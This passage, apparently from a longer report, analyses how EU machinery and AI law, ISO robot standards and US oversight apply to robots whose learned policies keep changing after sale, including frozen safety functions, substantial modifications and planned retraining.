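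An arm that adapts on site, the approach Humanoid wants to use, is the clearest case of self-evolving behaviour. The maker can test the limits that will still apply to a customer's robot six months later, though not the policy it will have by then. Because the maker planned for the robot to learn, a customer who follows the instructions doesn't legally become the manufacturer. A customer might become the manufacturer by bypassing a force limit to let the arm learn faster movements.

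A learned safety function is much harder to make compliant if it keeps learning on site. A person detector that adapts to dim lighting might become worse at detecting people in dark clothing, and the regulation requires the maker to prevent such a change. The maker would need a reliable test of every adapted version before the robot used it. It is simpler to let the work policy learn and keep the safety function frozen.

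### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has additional rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules were due to apply directly to machinery until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the Act now apply directly to AI in machines.

The European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in other regulated products, such as toys. Those duties begin earlier, on 2 December 2027, for stand-alone AI systems in sensitive areas, such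 as recruitment software.

An AI component in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment. The sorting arm's policy would therefore not normally be high-risk when a laser scanner provides the protection. The European Union clarified that AI intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. However, the new definition of "safety component" includes parts whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. A policy that handles knives might fit that definition, but it would probably be high-risk only if the machine also needed an outside assessment.

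The maker of an AI system determines its intended purpose. If a robot maker relied solely on a model such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 to stop the robot when someone approaches, the model would have a safety function. If the maker used the same model to back up a certified scanner, it could argue that the model was only an extra. This encourages makers to use conventional protection, but it also gives them a reason to describe a useful learned safeguard as a convenience.

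Household robots may come under different rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. The humanoid NEO connects to the internet wirelessly, so it might be exempt, but it is unclear from the regulation whether a humanoid counts as a household appliance.

The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment. From August 2028, a home robot with a high-risk AI system could therefore be subject to the Act, while a similar warehouse robot would be subject to the machinery version of the rules. If the same type of AI system was already on sale before that date, the Act's high-risk duties would apply only after a significant change to its design. The European Union doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

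### Standards for arms and balancing robots

The Machinery Regulation mostly sets goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. If a maker follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete cell. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, introduces robot classes and adds guidance on cybersecurity. The new edition doesn't appear to set rules for training data or for testing a retrained policy. A robot with a learned policy can still comply if conventional safety functions limit what the arm does.

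A learned safety function fits this approach poorly. One reliability level commonly used for robot safety functions allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures largely from the known failure rates of components, which don't include a network's failure to recognise a person who is crouching or carrying a large box.

ISO has also been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids. Stopping them safely is a central problem because a conventional emergency stop cuts the power, which can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. The Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, but it doesn't describe how a two-legged robot should reach a safe position.

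Work policies and safety functions are also harder to tell apart in robots that have to balance. A learned walking policy moves the robot to its work, but it also keeps the robot from falling on people, so an authority might treat it as a safety function. Retraining the policy could be a substantial modification if the maker hadn't planned the retraining and the robot then needed extra measures to stay stable. The planned standard is mainly about stability, so it may leave the rules for retraining to other standards.

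In the United States, no federal authority approves industrial robots before sale. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on rules for machinery, voluntary standards and employers' general duty to protect workers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous household robot but doesn't approve robots in advance. A maker can therefore usually install a new policy without government approval, though it may be liable if the policy injures someone.

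### Whether approval before sale can work

Recent debate in Europe has mostly been about which law should apply to AI in products. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament took up industry's concerns and wanted to exempt machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the AI Act. Parliament argued that these sectors already had strict rules and that a second layer would duplicate work and costs. Lawmakers eventually moved only machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules.

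EUROGIP explains that a machine builder should now need one assessment instead of two, and that lawmakers intended to move the duties rather than abolish them. Whether workers keep the same protection will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

Critics worry more about the period until then. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The article also warns that although manufacturers can follow AI standards during the transition, these standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

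Much of the delay comes from the postponement of the AI Act, not from moving machinery to another law. The high-risk duties for AI in products would have started in August 2028 even if machinery had not been moved. The Machinery Regulation sets its own limits on learning and requires a one-year record of some safety decisions. But the forklift might have no such record if its braking network were frozen, and only authorities could demand one. The regulation also lacks detailed rules on the quality of training data. The critics are therefore right to worry about missing evidence, although the law requires more than they suggest.

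The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until official ones are available, and to consider the latest scientific and technical knowledge to reduce the risk of liability.

An assessment before sale works well for the parts of a robot that learning can't change, such as a scanner or a force limit, but it is much weaker evidence of how the robot will behave within those limits once its policy has changed.

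Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the maker planned and documented them at the first assessment. The assessment can therefore cover a range of future versions, though its value depends on how well the maker predicted them. Article 43 isn't among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation, so learning machines may not get an equally explicit rule.

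The Commission must include monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These duties could matter more for a robot whose policy changes every month, because they would produce evidence about versions that didn't exist when the robot was sold. But they would apply only to high-risk AI, so they probably wouldn't cover a learned work policy behind a conventional scanner.
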